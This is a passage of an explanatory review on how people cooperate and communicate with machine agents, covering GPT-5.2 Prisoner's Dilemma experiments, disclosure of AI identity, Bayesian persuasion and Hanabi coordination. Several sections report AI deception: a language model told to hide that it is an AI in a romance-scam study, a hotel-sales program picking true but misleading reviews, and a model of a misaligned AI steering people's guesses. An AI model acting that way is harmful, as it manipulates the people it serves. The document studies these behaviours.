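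The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. But the agents' personas differed in many other ways, and the researchers didn't vary promise-breaking by itself, so the result doesn't show that machines should sometimes lie. A fair agent that always kept its word might have done better.

### Talking with GPT-5.2

A machine in a repeated game can also retaliate, which gives people a selfish reason to cooperate with it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied this in *Playing Against the Machine*, with 234 people at laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham. Each person played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned 0. After every round there was an 80% chance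 of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

Three groups played with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and knew it. A fourth group played with other participants:

| Partner | When they could chat | People | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
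| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

One conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, but chatting before every round added almost nothing. In Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier study of human pairs, chatting before every round added another 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people need later conversations to repair a relationship after someone defects. In every group, GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of about 90% or more of its games and seldom defected first, so there was less to repair.

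Cooperation was the better plan even without chat. Against grim trigger, the unforgiving strategy, the two extreme plans earn on average

$$\text{always cooperate: } \frac{30}{1-0.8} = 150 \qquad \text{always defect: } 37 + \frac{0.8 \times 17}{1-0.8} = 105$$

Always defecting against tit-for-tat also earns 105. The participants couldn't know at the start that GPT-5.2 would play roughly tit-for-tat. Some seem to have worked it out, because the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three silent games to 52% in the last three. Participants who could talk with GPT-5.2 could learn its rule directly, because it stated a recognisable one in 98% of its conversations before a game, most often tit-for-tat.

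With chat before every round, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 about 8 points more than with another person. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. So there was no sign in these games that people cooperated less with a machine.

However, the design doesn't show that talking *removed* a penalty, because no pairs of people played without chat. These participants might have cooperated as much with a silent machine as with a silent person, perhaps because they were used to chatbots. But Anwar and Georgalos cite three studies from 2025 in which people still cooperated less when they knew their partner was an AI.

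The groups also differed in location and chat time. The two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster, and the other two played in Birmingham. Pairs of people had 40 seconds to chat before each round, while people paired with GPT-5.2 had 120 seconds, partly because the model was slow to reply. The researchers expect the change of laboratory to matter little, since both laboratories recruit similar students and used the same procedures. The change of laboratory almost certainly can't explain a 35-point effect of chat, but together with the different chat times it might explain an 8-point difference between partners.

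### How people played, and who defected first

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which mixture of six strategies best fitted people's choices, allowing for occasional slips:

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
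| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two others | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Constant defection almost disappeared once people could chat. When they could chat before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and constant cooperation with GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with the AI.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. Constant cooperation and tit-for-tat differ only after a defection, and in the group that chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection in the same game. These participants may have been willing to retaliate but never had a reason to. The drop in tit-for-tat was also statistically significant, while the rise in constant cooperation fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

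The record of who defected first is easier to interpret:

| Chat with GPT-5.2 | Games in which cooperation broke down | Breakdowns in which the person defected first |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% | 99.6% |
| Once, before each game | 27% | 82% |
| Before every round | 32% | 95% |

People therefore started nearly all the breakdowns in cooperation, but GPT-5.2 helped prolong them. Without chat, it punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, and in around 60% of cases it kept punishing until the game ended. People forgave defections sooner. A machine that forgave as S++ does might have restored cooperation in more of these games.

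### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos report that players who promised to cooperate if their partner cooperated kept their word in 94% to 98% of cases, but players who threatened to punish a defection followed through only half the time. The researchers take this to mean that the participants feel bound by a promise even to a machine.

Judging by the paper's own data, these percentages mostly describe how faithfully GPT-5.2, rather than people, did what it said. When chat was available before every round, GPT-5.2 made threats in 64% of its turns and people in only 1.6% of theirs. People made about 14 threats in total, but the figure for threats is based on 108 cases, so GPT-5.2 must have made at least 94 of them. It also made nearly all the conditional promises.

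The unfulfilled threats also weren't necessarily bluffs. The researchers looked at threats that a player made after the partner had defected in the previous round, and checked whether the player then defected. If GPT-5.2 proposed going back to cooperation, warned that it would punish the *next* defection, and then cooperated as it had offered to, this could count as an unfulfilled threat.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether people keep promises to machines. People who promised to cooperate with another person did so 85% of the time, compared with 78% after messages without a promise, but the difference wasn't significant. The study doesn't report a corresponding figure for promises people made to GPT-5.2.

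Better evidence comes from games run by Wang, Song and colleagues, in which people often agreed to cooperate and then defected, more often with machines than with humans. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1996 experiment with computer partners. People apparently do feel less bound by a promise to a machine, so an agent shouldn't rely on people's promises alone.

### Learning to choose the machine

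In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned the partners. Outside the laboratory, people can often choose their partners, and a machine that nobody chooses has no chance to cooperate. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) argues for measuring this preference by asking whether people would play with an agent again if they could decline.

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people and machines competed for partners. In the game, a "selector" has 10 points and can keep them or invest in one of two candidates. The chosen candidate receives 30 points and decides how many to give back. Before choosing, the selector can ask both candidates the same question and read their answers. Selectors met a new pair in each round and never learned who anyone was, so they could only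 learn about candidates in general.

The researchers ran three experiments with 975 participants, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for the machine candidates. In the first, nobody knew which candidates were machines. The machines gave back 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for people. The machines' messages were also about two and a half times as long, so an attentive selector could have used length to tell them apart. Choosing whichever candidate wrote more would have picked a machine in 95% of the rounds that included one.

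But selectors chose machines and people about equally often. They credited human candidates with the machines' generosity and blamed the machines for the humans' selfishness. As a result, they made the most profitable choice in only 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in groups without machines.

In the second experiment, the researchers labelled the machines. Selectors avoided them at first, but came to prefer them after learning that they returned more than human candidates. A third experiment with twice as many rounds broadly confirmed this.

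This looks like the opposite of the S++ result, where people were still reluctant after 50 rounds, but the selector is in the position of the first player in the Trust game, who gains by trusting a reliable partner and has no chance to exploit it. People can learn to trust a machine with their money and still feel free to cheat it when they get the chance. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether human candidates would return a machine's favour, because the selectors were never machines.

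### Whether the machine learned to cooperate

A machine can get people to cooperate without having learned how from them. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of almost every game, before it had seen its partner do anything, so this behavior must have come from its earlier training or its instructions. Because the researchers reset it before each game, it carried nothing over from one game to the next. Within a game, it adapted in a limited way by responding to the person's moves and messages.

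The other language-model agents had even less opportunity to learn. Wang and his co-authors assigned each agent its character in advance, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept their machines from learning during the experiment. These studies are good evidence of how people treat an openly identified machine, but they don't show that a reinforcement learner could learn to establish cooperation with someone who knows it is a machine.

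S++ did learn during play, but with people it learned to expect less, and it couldn't talk. Whiting and colleagues came closest to testing a learner that could talk and was openly a machine, using a robot that ran S#. Signalling helped the robot a great deal, but people still cooperated with it less than with each other, according to a 2021 summary of that work by Karpus and colleagues.

A machine that starts out cooperative has an advantage over one that must learn to cooperate, since people may judge it by the first few rounds. But it can also mislead people who expect every machine to behave the same way. A machine that had learned to maximise its owner's profit could easily exploit someone who has concluded from GPT-5.2 that machines rarely defect first.

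### The ethics of disclosure

If disclosure reduces cooperation, designers have a reason to let machines pass as human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues discuss the example of Google Duplex, a voice assistant that booked restaurant tables by phone and used human-sounding hesitations such as "um". Critics called it deceitful.

They argue that only the people whom a machine would deceive can decide whether the deception is acceptable. But a machine can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to agree in advance on a general policy that allows such deception in some situations.

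The researchers compare hiding a machine's identity to having musicians audition behind a screen, which stops a jury from acting on its prejudices and gets the orchestra better players. They note that the comparison is imperfect because blind auditions are also fairer to the musicians, whereas nobody owes a machine fairness. Hiding a machine's identity would make cooperation more efficient, but it would deny the people it deceives some respect and dignity.

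Another difference is that a jury knows about the screen and chose to put it there, while someone talking to a disguised machine may not know that anything is hidden. Who benefits also matters. In the block game, S# kept the larger share of the gains from cooperation, so disguising it would have helped its owner more than the person it played with.

Hiding a machine's identity can also hurt people in ways that a cooperation rate doesn't measure. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, selectors lost money because they couldn't tell generous machines from less generous people. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that people who mistake an AI teammate for a human waste effort on social niceties that don't benefit the machine.

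Hiding that a partner is a machine is most dangerous when the machine's owner means harm. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 people exchanged messages with a human and a language model that was told never to admit it was an AI. They trusted the model more than the human and complied with it more often. When the researchers later revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. A rule that let machines pose as people to make cooperation easier would also make this kind of fraud easier.

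Disclosure has drawbacks outside games too. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that admitted using AI were trusted less. The decline was smaller among people with a positive view of AI. A person was still responsible for the work in those experiments, so the results may not apply directly to a machine partner.

The ten points that S++ lost through disclosure can't be compared directly with the 35 points that GPT-5.2 gained from one conversation, because the two figures come from different games, machines and groups of people. An undisclosed machine can also talk to its partner, and if conversation helps disclosed and undisclosed machines equally, the disclosed one would still be ten points behind. To find out whether conversation can make up for the loss from disclosure, researchers would need to have the same machine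 play with and without chat, both when people know it is a machine and when they don't.

For many practical decisions, however, the useful comparison is between an openly artificial agent and a human, rather than a disguised machine. A company that wants an openly artificial negotiator needs to know whether it will do worse than a human one. GPT-5.2 and the fair agents did no worse than humans, at least at getting people to cooperate. Both could talk and would not let people exploit them indefinitely. Where the law requires a machine to identify itself, those two abilities probably matter more than sounding human.

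## What an agent needs in order to share information strategically

In most of the experiments so far, players could mainly tell each other what they planned to do. In everyday bargaining, each side also knows things the other doesn't, such as which dates it could really manage. An agent acting for one side has to decide what to reveal, when and to whom, and whether to believe the reply.

An agent needs to judge when to reveal information, because revealing it can help both sides find a deal but can also weaken the side that reveals it. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) surveys agents that Kraus and her colleagues built to interact with people. In one setting, called "revelation games", two players choose whether to reveal private information truthfully before two rounds of bargaining. Revealing it leaves fewer possible deals to search through, but the other player may exploit it.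 An agent called SIGAL, which learned from data how people bargain and what they reveal, gave away its information gradually. It earned more than people and more than agents that followed a game-theoretic equilibrium, though most of its advantage came from making better offers and less came from what it revealed.

Another of these games tested whether an agent should trust other players' promises. Players agreed to exchange resources but could then send less than they had promised. In equilibrium nobody keeps an agreement, and agents that played the equilibrium strategy with people usually failed to reach their goal. An agent called PAL instead learned to predict how fully people would keep their agreements. It outperformed people in Lebanon, the United States and Israel, three countries with widely different negotiating habits.

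### Announcing a plan and revealing a fact

S# mostly announces its intentions, with statements like "I'll cooperate if you do", and its partner can check them by watching the next move. An announcement hardly needs checking when the speaker benefits from keeping to it. For example, two people who meet in a corridor both want to avoid a collision, so if one says "I'll keep left", the other has good reason to believe it. A promise to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to believe, because the speaker gains by breaking it.

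A claim about a private fact, such as "this car has never been in an accident", is usually harder to check than a stated intention. A buyer who walks away may never find out whether it was true. A seller can also mislead without lying, by mentioning the new tyres but not the faulty gearbox. The good results from S#'s messages and from chat with GPT-5.2 concern intentions, so they are weak evidence about how either would handle private facts.

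### Cheap talk and committed rules

Economists have two standard models of how an informed sender influences a receiver who has to act. One is cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The sender learns the facts and then chooses any message it likes, true or false. In their model, the further the two players' interests diverge, the vaguer the messages become. There is always an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, since a sender gains nothing by giving information to a receiver who ignores it.

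In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow let the sender commit to a rule before it learns the facts. The rule fixes how likely each message is in each situation, and the receiver knows the rule. A school that publishes its grading policy and sticks to it is roughly in this position. The commitment restricts what the sender can say, but it helps the sender because it gives the receiver a reason to take the messages seriously.

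A machine may not be able to truly commit to a rule for sharing information. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) give the usual reason for assuming it can, which is that a sender who meets many receivers over time needs a reputation for credibility. They point out that this works only if earlier receivers can pass on what they learned. Otherwise the sender can announce one rule and follow another.

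### One message, two receivers

Suppose an option is good with probability 0.3. The receiver gains 1 by accepting a good option, loses 1 by accepting a bad one, and gets 0 by refusing. The sender knows whether the option is good and earns 1 whenever the receiver accepts. Without any information, accepting yields 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a rational receiver refuses. Cheap talk doesn't help if they interact only once, because the sender would recommend the option either way.

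The sender does much better if it commits to a rule, such as always recommending a good option and recommending a bad one three times in seven. In 100 cases, it recommends all 30 good options and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of its recommendations are right, so accepting one is as good for the receiver as refusing it. The usual convention is that the receiver accepts when the two choices are equally good, so it accepts the option in 60% of cases, twice as often as the option is good.

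This depends heavily on the receiver switching from "no" to "yes" at exactly 50%. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study receivers who make mistakes, and make them more often when little is at stake. Their receiver follows a logit rule, which here gives

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2q-1)}}$$

Here *q* is the probability the receiver assigns to the option being good, so 2*q* − 1 is the expected gain from accepting. β is the receiver's sensitivity to that gain. At β = 0 the receiver accepts half the time, whatever it believes, and at a very high β it is almost perfectly rational. With β = 5, the receiver accepts 50% of the time when *q* is 0.5, 88% when *q* is 0.7, and under 1% when *q* is 0, meaning it is certain that the option is bad.

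The two receivers respond to four rules as follows. Under the middle two rules, the sender recommends every good option and just enough bad ones to reach the stated reliability.

| Sender's rule | Rational receiver accepts | Logit receiver accepts | Rational receiver earns | Logit receiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0% | 12% | 0 | −0.05 |
| Recommendations right 50% of the time | 60% | 30% | 0 | 0.00 |
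| Recommendations right 70% of the time | 43% | 38% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The rule that was best with a rational receiver gets the logit receiver to accept about 30% of the time, the same rate as full disclosure, so the sender gains nothing by misleading it. The sender does better by recommending bad options less often (in about 13 of every 100 cases instead of 30), because the receiver then follows its advice much more often. With the rational receiver, the same change would lower the acceptance rate by 17 percentage points.

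The best message depends on who hears it, so a sender can do better by speaking to people separately. If half of an audience is rational and half follows the logit rule, the sender can get an average acceptance of 49% by using a different messaging rule for each group, compared with at most 45% for a single public message.

### Learning how a receiver responds

The example supports flexibility, but tailoring a message sometimes gains little. Feng and colleagues prove that when a sender cares only about acceptance, a suitable rule designed for a rational receiver always achieves at least half of what the best tailored rule would, however error-prone the receiver is. In the example, it achieves 30 of a possible 38 points. If the sender's payoff also depends on the facts, no single rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best result. This limit applies to an online store that loses money on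 returned goods, because it cares which purchases people make as well as how many.

Experiments with people have also given mixed results. Kraus and her colleagues built two agents for games in which the agent tries to influence a person's choice by giving them truthful but possibly partial information. One agent played the equilibrium strategy, which assumes a fully rational receiver. The other used a model learned from people's behaviour, which assumes that people weigh the features of each option in their own way and usually, but not always, choose the one they value most, much like the logit receiver.

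In a game about choosing a road, the agent with the learned model scored significantly higher. In another, called the Sandwich game, it had no significant advantage. Kraus suggests that this is because the Sandwich game was about making a profit, and people may find it easier to maximise money than a score based on time. That is plausible, but the games differed in other ways too, so comparing them can't confirm it.

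An agent may also have to learn about a receiver while dealing with them. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, analyse a receiver who gives messages too little weight. If the evidence justifies a belief of ν and the receiver started at μ₀, the receiver acts on

$$\hat\nu = \alpha\nu + (1-\alpha)\mu_0$$

A receiver with α = 1 takes the evidence at face value, and one with α = 0 ignores it. If α is 0.5 in the worked example, a recommendation that is right half the time raises the receiver's belief only from 0.3 to 0.4, so the receiver always refuses. The recommendation has to be right 70% of the time to raise the belief to the 0.5 needed to persuade the receiver. If α is below about 0.29, even conclusive evidence doesn't persuade the receiver.

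The sender doesn't know α and sees only whether the receiver accepts. It loses much less by making its recommendations too reliable than by making them too unreliable. With α = 0.5, recommendations that are right 75% of the time get accepted in 40% of cases instead of the possible 43%, but recommendations that are right 65% of the time never get accepted. Pan and colleagues therefore have the sender start with very reliable messages and lower their reliability in small steps. When the receiver refuses, the sender goes back to the last message that worked and continues in much finer steps.

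They measure the total loss compared with a sender who knew α from the start. Over *T* rounds, this loss grows no faster than log log *T*, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate. Squaring the number of rounds adds only a constant to the bound. The bound for an ordinary binary search, which keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range, grows with log *T*, so squaring the number of rounds doubles it.

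This is a purely mathematical result about a receiver whose α never changes. Real people who accept a bad option on an agent's advice may give its next message less weight. In that case, a failed test would do the agent more harm than the loss of one acceptance. This would strengthen the case for starting with reliable messages but make the guarantee less useful.

### Signals that keep their meaning

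A message also has to mean the same thing to both sides, and self-play doesn't ensure this. Lin and colleagues trained pairs of simulated learners on a problem much like the worked example. A professor recommends students, a third of whom are strong, and an employer decides whom to hire. The professor can send only a 0 or a 1. In some training runs 1 came to mean "strong", and in others "weak". Each employer understood its own professor perfectly, but an employer paired with a professor from another run could take every "strong" as "weak" and every "weak" as "strong".

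The card game Hanabi is a richer test. The players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. As *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) explains, hints are limited and use up a turn, so good players often rely on conventions to give them more than their literal meaning. For example, a hint that a card is red may mean "play this one now".

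Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way to keep agents from inventing private codes. They explain their idea with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both receive a reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two copies of an agent trained together learn to choose the same one of the nine levers, but nothing distinguishes it from the other eight. A separately trained agent will probably have settled on a different one, so the chance of matching is 1 in 9 and the average reward is 0.11. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can both single out.

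Other-Play builds this reasoning into self-play. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself for whom the interchangeable parts of the game have been shuffled:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J\bigl(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\bigr)$$

*J* is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random from Φ, the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ swaps the colours, so a code such as "a blue hint means discard your first card" stops working because the partner may see blue as green.

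Hu and colleagues tested agents both with their training partners and with agents from separate training runs. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, which encouraged them to rely on what they knew about the cards.

| Training | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
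| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One self-play agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Twenty members of a board-game club played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The researchers call these results preliminary. They also mention that an earlier agent, hand-coded to play well with people, averaged around 15 points, so Other-Play may have been no better than careful hand-coding.

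Other-Play has two weaknesses. Someone has to tell the agent which parts of the game are interchangeable, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these automatically is computationally hard. Shuffling the colours also doesn't eliminate every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

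Outside simple games, transferring what an agent has learned about people to a new setting also takes substantial effort. Kraus reports that her group could adjust SIGAL to similar games without collecting new data, but that a completely new setting took a lot of work. NegoChat, an agent that negotiates in ordinary language, was based on data from Israel and Egypt, and the group spent considerable time and effort adapting it for use elsewhere.

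### What people want from a teammate

People may dislike an agent that gets good results with them, and they are then less likely to act on its hints. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) follows up a 2021 MIT study of Hanabi, which found that people don't necessarily prefer the agent with which they score higher. The 2021 study left open whether people could prefer any learned agent to one that follows handwritten rules.

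In the new study, 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing what kind of agent either one was. The participants rated each agent on trust, predictability, teamwork and how well they and the agent understood each other. The researchers then compared these ratings with measurements of how the agents played.

People's scores with an agent correlated only weakly with their ratings of it (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). An agent's cross-play score, which measures how well it plays with a range of unrelated programs, had no significant relation to its rating. The Other-Play agent had the highest cross-play score, but people gave it fairly low ratings, similar to those of a rule-based agent called SmartBot. This is a problem for anyone who uses cross-play as a substitute for testing with people.

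Some learned agents earned some of the highest ratings, which answers the question left open in 2021. Their training method, off-belief learning, starts with an agent that uses only what the cards and hints literally show and infers nothing from its partner's choices. Each later version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it. An agent trained this way has little chance to develop an arbitrary code, so a newcomer can interpret its moves from the rules of the game.

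People also reacted badly to moves that looked senseless. They could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, that card was already known to be unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a card known to be playable 1 percentage point more often would lower an agent's teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. That estimate goes well beyond the data, since every agent in the comparison made this mistake in at most 0.5% of moves. With so few agents, some other difference between them might also explain the ratings.

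### How quickly trust disappears

An agent that has to learn what its messages mean to a partner may have little time to do so. In the Hanabi test with people, each person played one game with each agent, and the game ended after three wrongly played cards. A person who misread a hint could easily play one of those wrong cards.

Simulated receivers can also permanently stop responding to messages. Lin and colleagues explain that a learning sender's early messages are nearly random, so the receiver learns to ignore them, and the sender then has no reason to make them more informative. In the recommendation problem, two of the five methods they tested ended this way, with both agents doing as badly as possible. The agents avoided this outcome when the researchers added a constraint to the sender's training that penalised the sender if the receiver would have done better by treating a message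 as though it had been a different one.

However, the best test with people doesn't support this concern. In *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games*, Raifer, Rotman and colleagues (2021) studied a game in which a travel agent tries to sell ten hotels in a row to the same customer. For each hotel, the travel agent sees seven real reviews with their scores and shows the customer the text of one. If the customer accepts the hotel, the travel agent earns 1 point. The customer earns one of the seven scores, drawn at random, minus 8, and so loses points by accepting a bad hotel. Both then see the result.

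The researchers trained two models on 408 games between people, one to predict whether a customer would accept and the other to predict the travel agent's future earnings. Their program used both to search for the review that would earn it the most over the rest of the game. With six kinds of simulated customer, it sold an average of 7.02 hotels, compared with 6.89 under a simple rule of always showing the highest-scoring review. The program did better with the more reluctant customers, where a reputation for exaggerating should hurt most.

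The order reversed when 100 people played with each of them:

| Who chose the reviews | Hotels sold, out of 10 | Customer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | 7.44 | 1.03 |
| Always the highest-scoring review | 8.03 | 2.21 |

A travel agent that always showed a hotel in its best light still sold eight out of ten, and its customers also earned more. This is probably because a sender who exaggerates in the same way every time can still be informative. Five of the six good hotels had a review with a perfect score of 10, so most of the glowing texts went with good hotels. Customers accepted far less often when there was no such review.

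The researchers note that the simple rule and the program did about equally well among customers who accepted no more than eight hotels. That comparison leaves out half of the simple rule's customers and 30% of the program's. Because the choice of reviews affects how many hotels people accept, leaving these customers out may remove part of the effect the comparison is supposed to measure.

Ten rounds may be too few for people to lose trust, or people may expect a travel agent to exaggerate and allow for it. Either way, the claim that people stop trusting a self-interested sender within a few rounds needs better evidence. The case that people lose trust quickly is stronger in tasks like Hanabi, where a few misunderstandings can end the game.

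### When honesty is good enough

The worked example assumed that the sender wants acceptance even when it harms the receiver. If the sender instead values the receiver's payoff as much as its own, accepting a good option is worth 2 to the sender and accepting a bad one is worth 1 − 1 = 0. The sender then gains only when the receiver accepts a good option, and full disclosure maximizes how often this happens with any receiver who is more likely to accept when the evidence is better. With the logit receiver, full disclosure is worth 0.60 to this sender, compared with 0.53 for recommendations that are right 70% of the time and 0.30 for those that are right half the time.

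A sender whose interests match the receiver's doesn't need to know whether the receiver is rational, error-prone or sceptical. Much of the argument for adapting to different receivers therefore applies only when interests conflict. A designer who can choose the agent's goals can avoid the problem by building an honest agent, and will often do as well as a designer who tries to model each receiver.

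Even an honest agent has to decide what to share. Hanabi players have identical interests and the rules don't allow false hints, but they still have to choose among several true hints and guess how their partner will interpret the one they give. A doctor with five minutes to explain a diagnosis can't say everything, so they need to know what the patient already understands. An honest agent may also reveal too much. In a revelation game, a player who always discloses its private information may help an opponent negotiate a better deal.

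### Cooperation and manipulation

A receiver's acceptance rate doesn't show whether the sender cooperated with them or manipulated them. In the worked example, the logit receiver accepts 30% of the time under both full disclosure and the half-reliable recommendations, but earns 0.29 with full disclosure and practically nothing with the recommendations.

The Nash bargaining solution, which Crandall and colleagues used to define mutual cooperation, helps distinguish persuasion from cooperation here because it maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The receiver can guarantee itself 0 by refusing everything, which also leaves the sender with 0, so gains are measured from there. Under full disclosure, each side gains 0.3, and the product is 0.09. When recommendations are right 70% of the time, the sender gains 0.43 and the receiver 0.17, and the product is about 0.07. When they are right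 half the time, the sender gains 0.6 and the receiver nothing, so the product is 0. The most persuasive rule is therefore the least cooperative of the three, even though the receiver knows the rule and accepts voluntarily.

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much a person can learn from an AI system with different aims. In their model, the person tries to guess a list of yes-or-no facts, while the AI system's goal is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible, whatever the truth. The system commits to the rule for sending messages that best serves this goal. The person can get at most 1.5 times as many facts right as they would without any message. If the facts are independent, the person gains nothing.

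In the worked example, which is the simplest case, always guessing "bad" is right 70% of the time. Following the half-reliable recommendations is also right 70% of the time, in 30 of the 60 cases with a recommendation and all 40 without one. When facts are linked, the system can't always distort each one separately, because a message about one also reveals something about the others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six linked facts in which the person gets about 26% more right.

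The limit of 1.5 is a maximum, so a person may learn nothing from a misaligned system. In the model, the messages can't harm the person, because a rational receiver who knows the system's rule for choosing messages can always ignore them. Someone who doesn't know the rule lacks this protection. This is probably the more common case with a learning agent, whose rule is encoded in a neural network and may change as it gathers data.

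A ban on lying doesn't prevent manipulation either. The hotel program could show only genuine reviews. When it had to sell a poor hotel to a simulated customer, it showed a review praising the location in 93% of cases and one praising the nearby metro in 53%. These reviews drew attention to the hotel's surroundings, which its failings didn't affect. The program's training rewarded only sales and did not reward showing customers what they most needed to know.

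To tell whether an agent cooperates, researchers need to compare how well the receiver does with the agent's message, with no message, and with all the facts. Raifer and colleagues reported the customers' payoffs, which showed that the simpler rule was better for both sides. Kraus likewise reports that NegoChat reached better agreements for itself than an earlier agent did, while the people it negotiated with did worse on average. For the road game, she reports only that the agent with the learned model scored higher. That agent may have helped people by giving them clearer advice, or it may have learned to lead them onto roads that suited itself.
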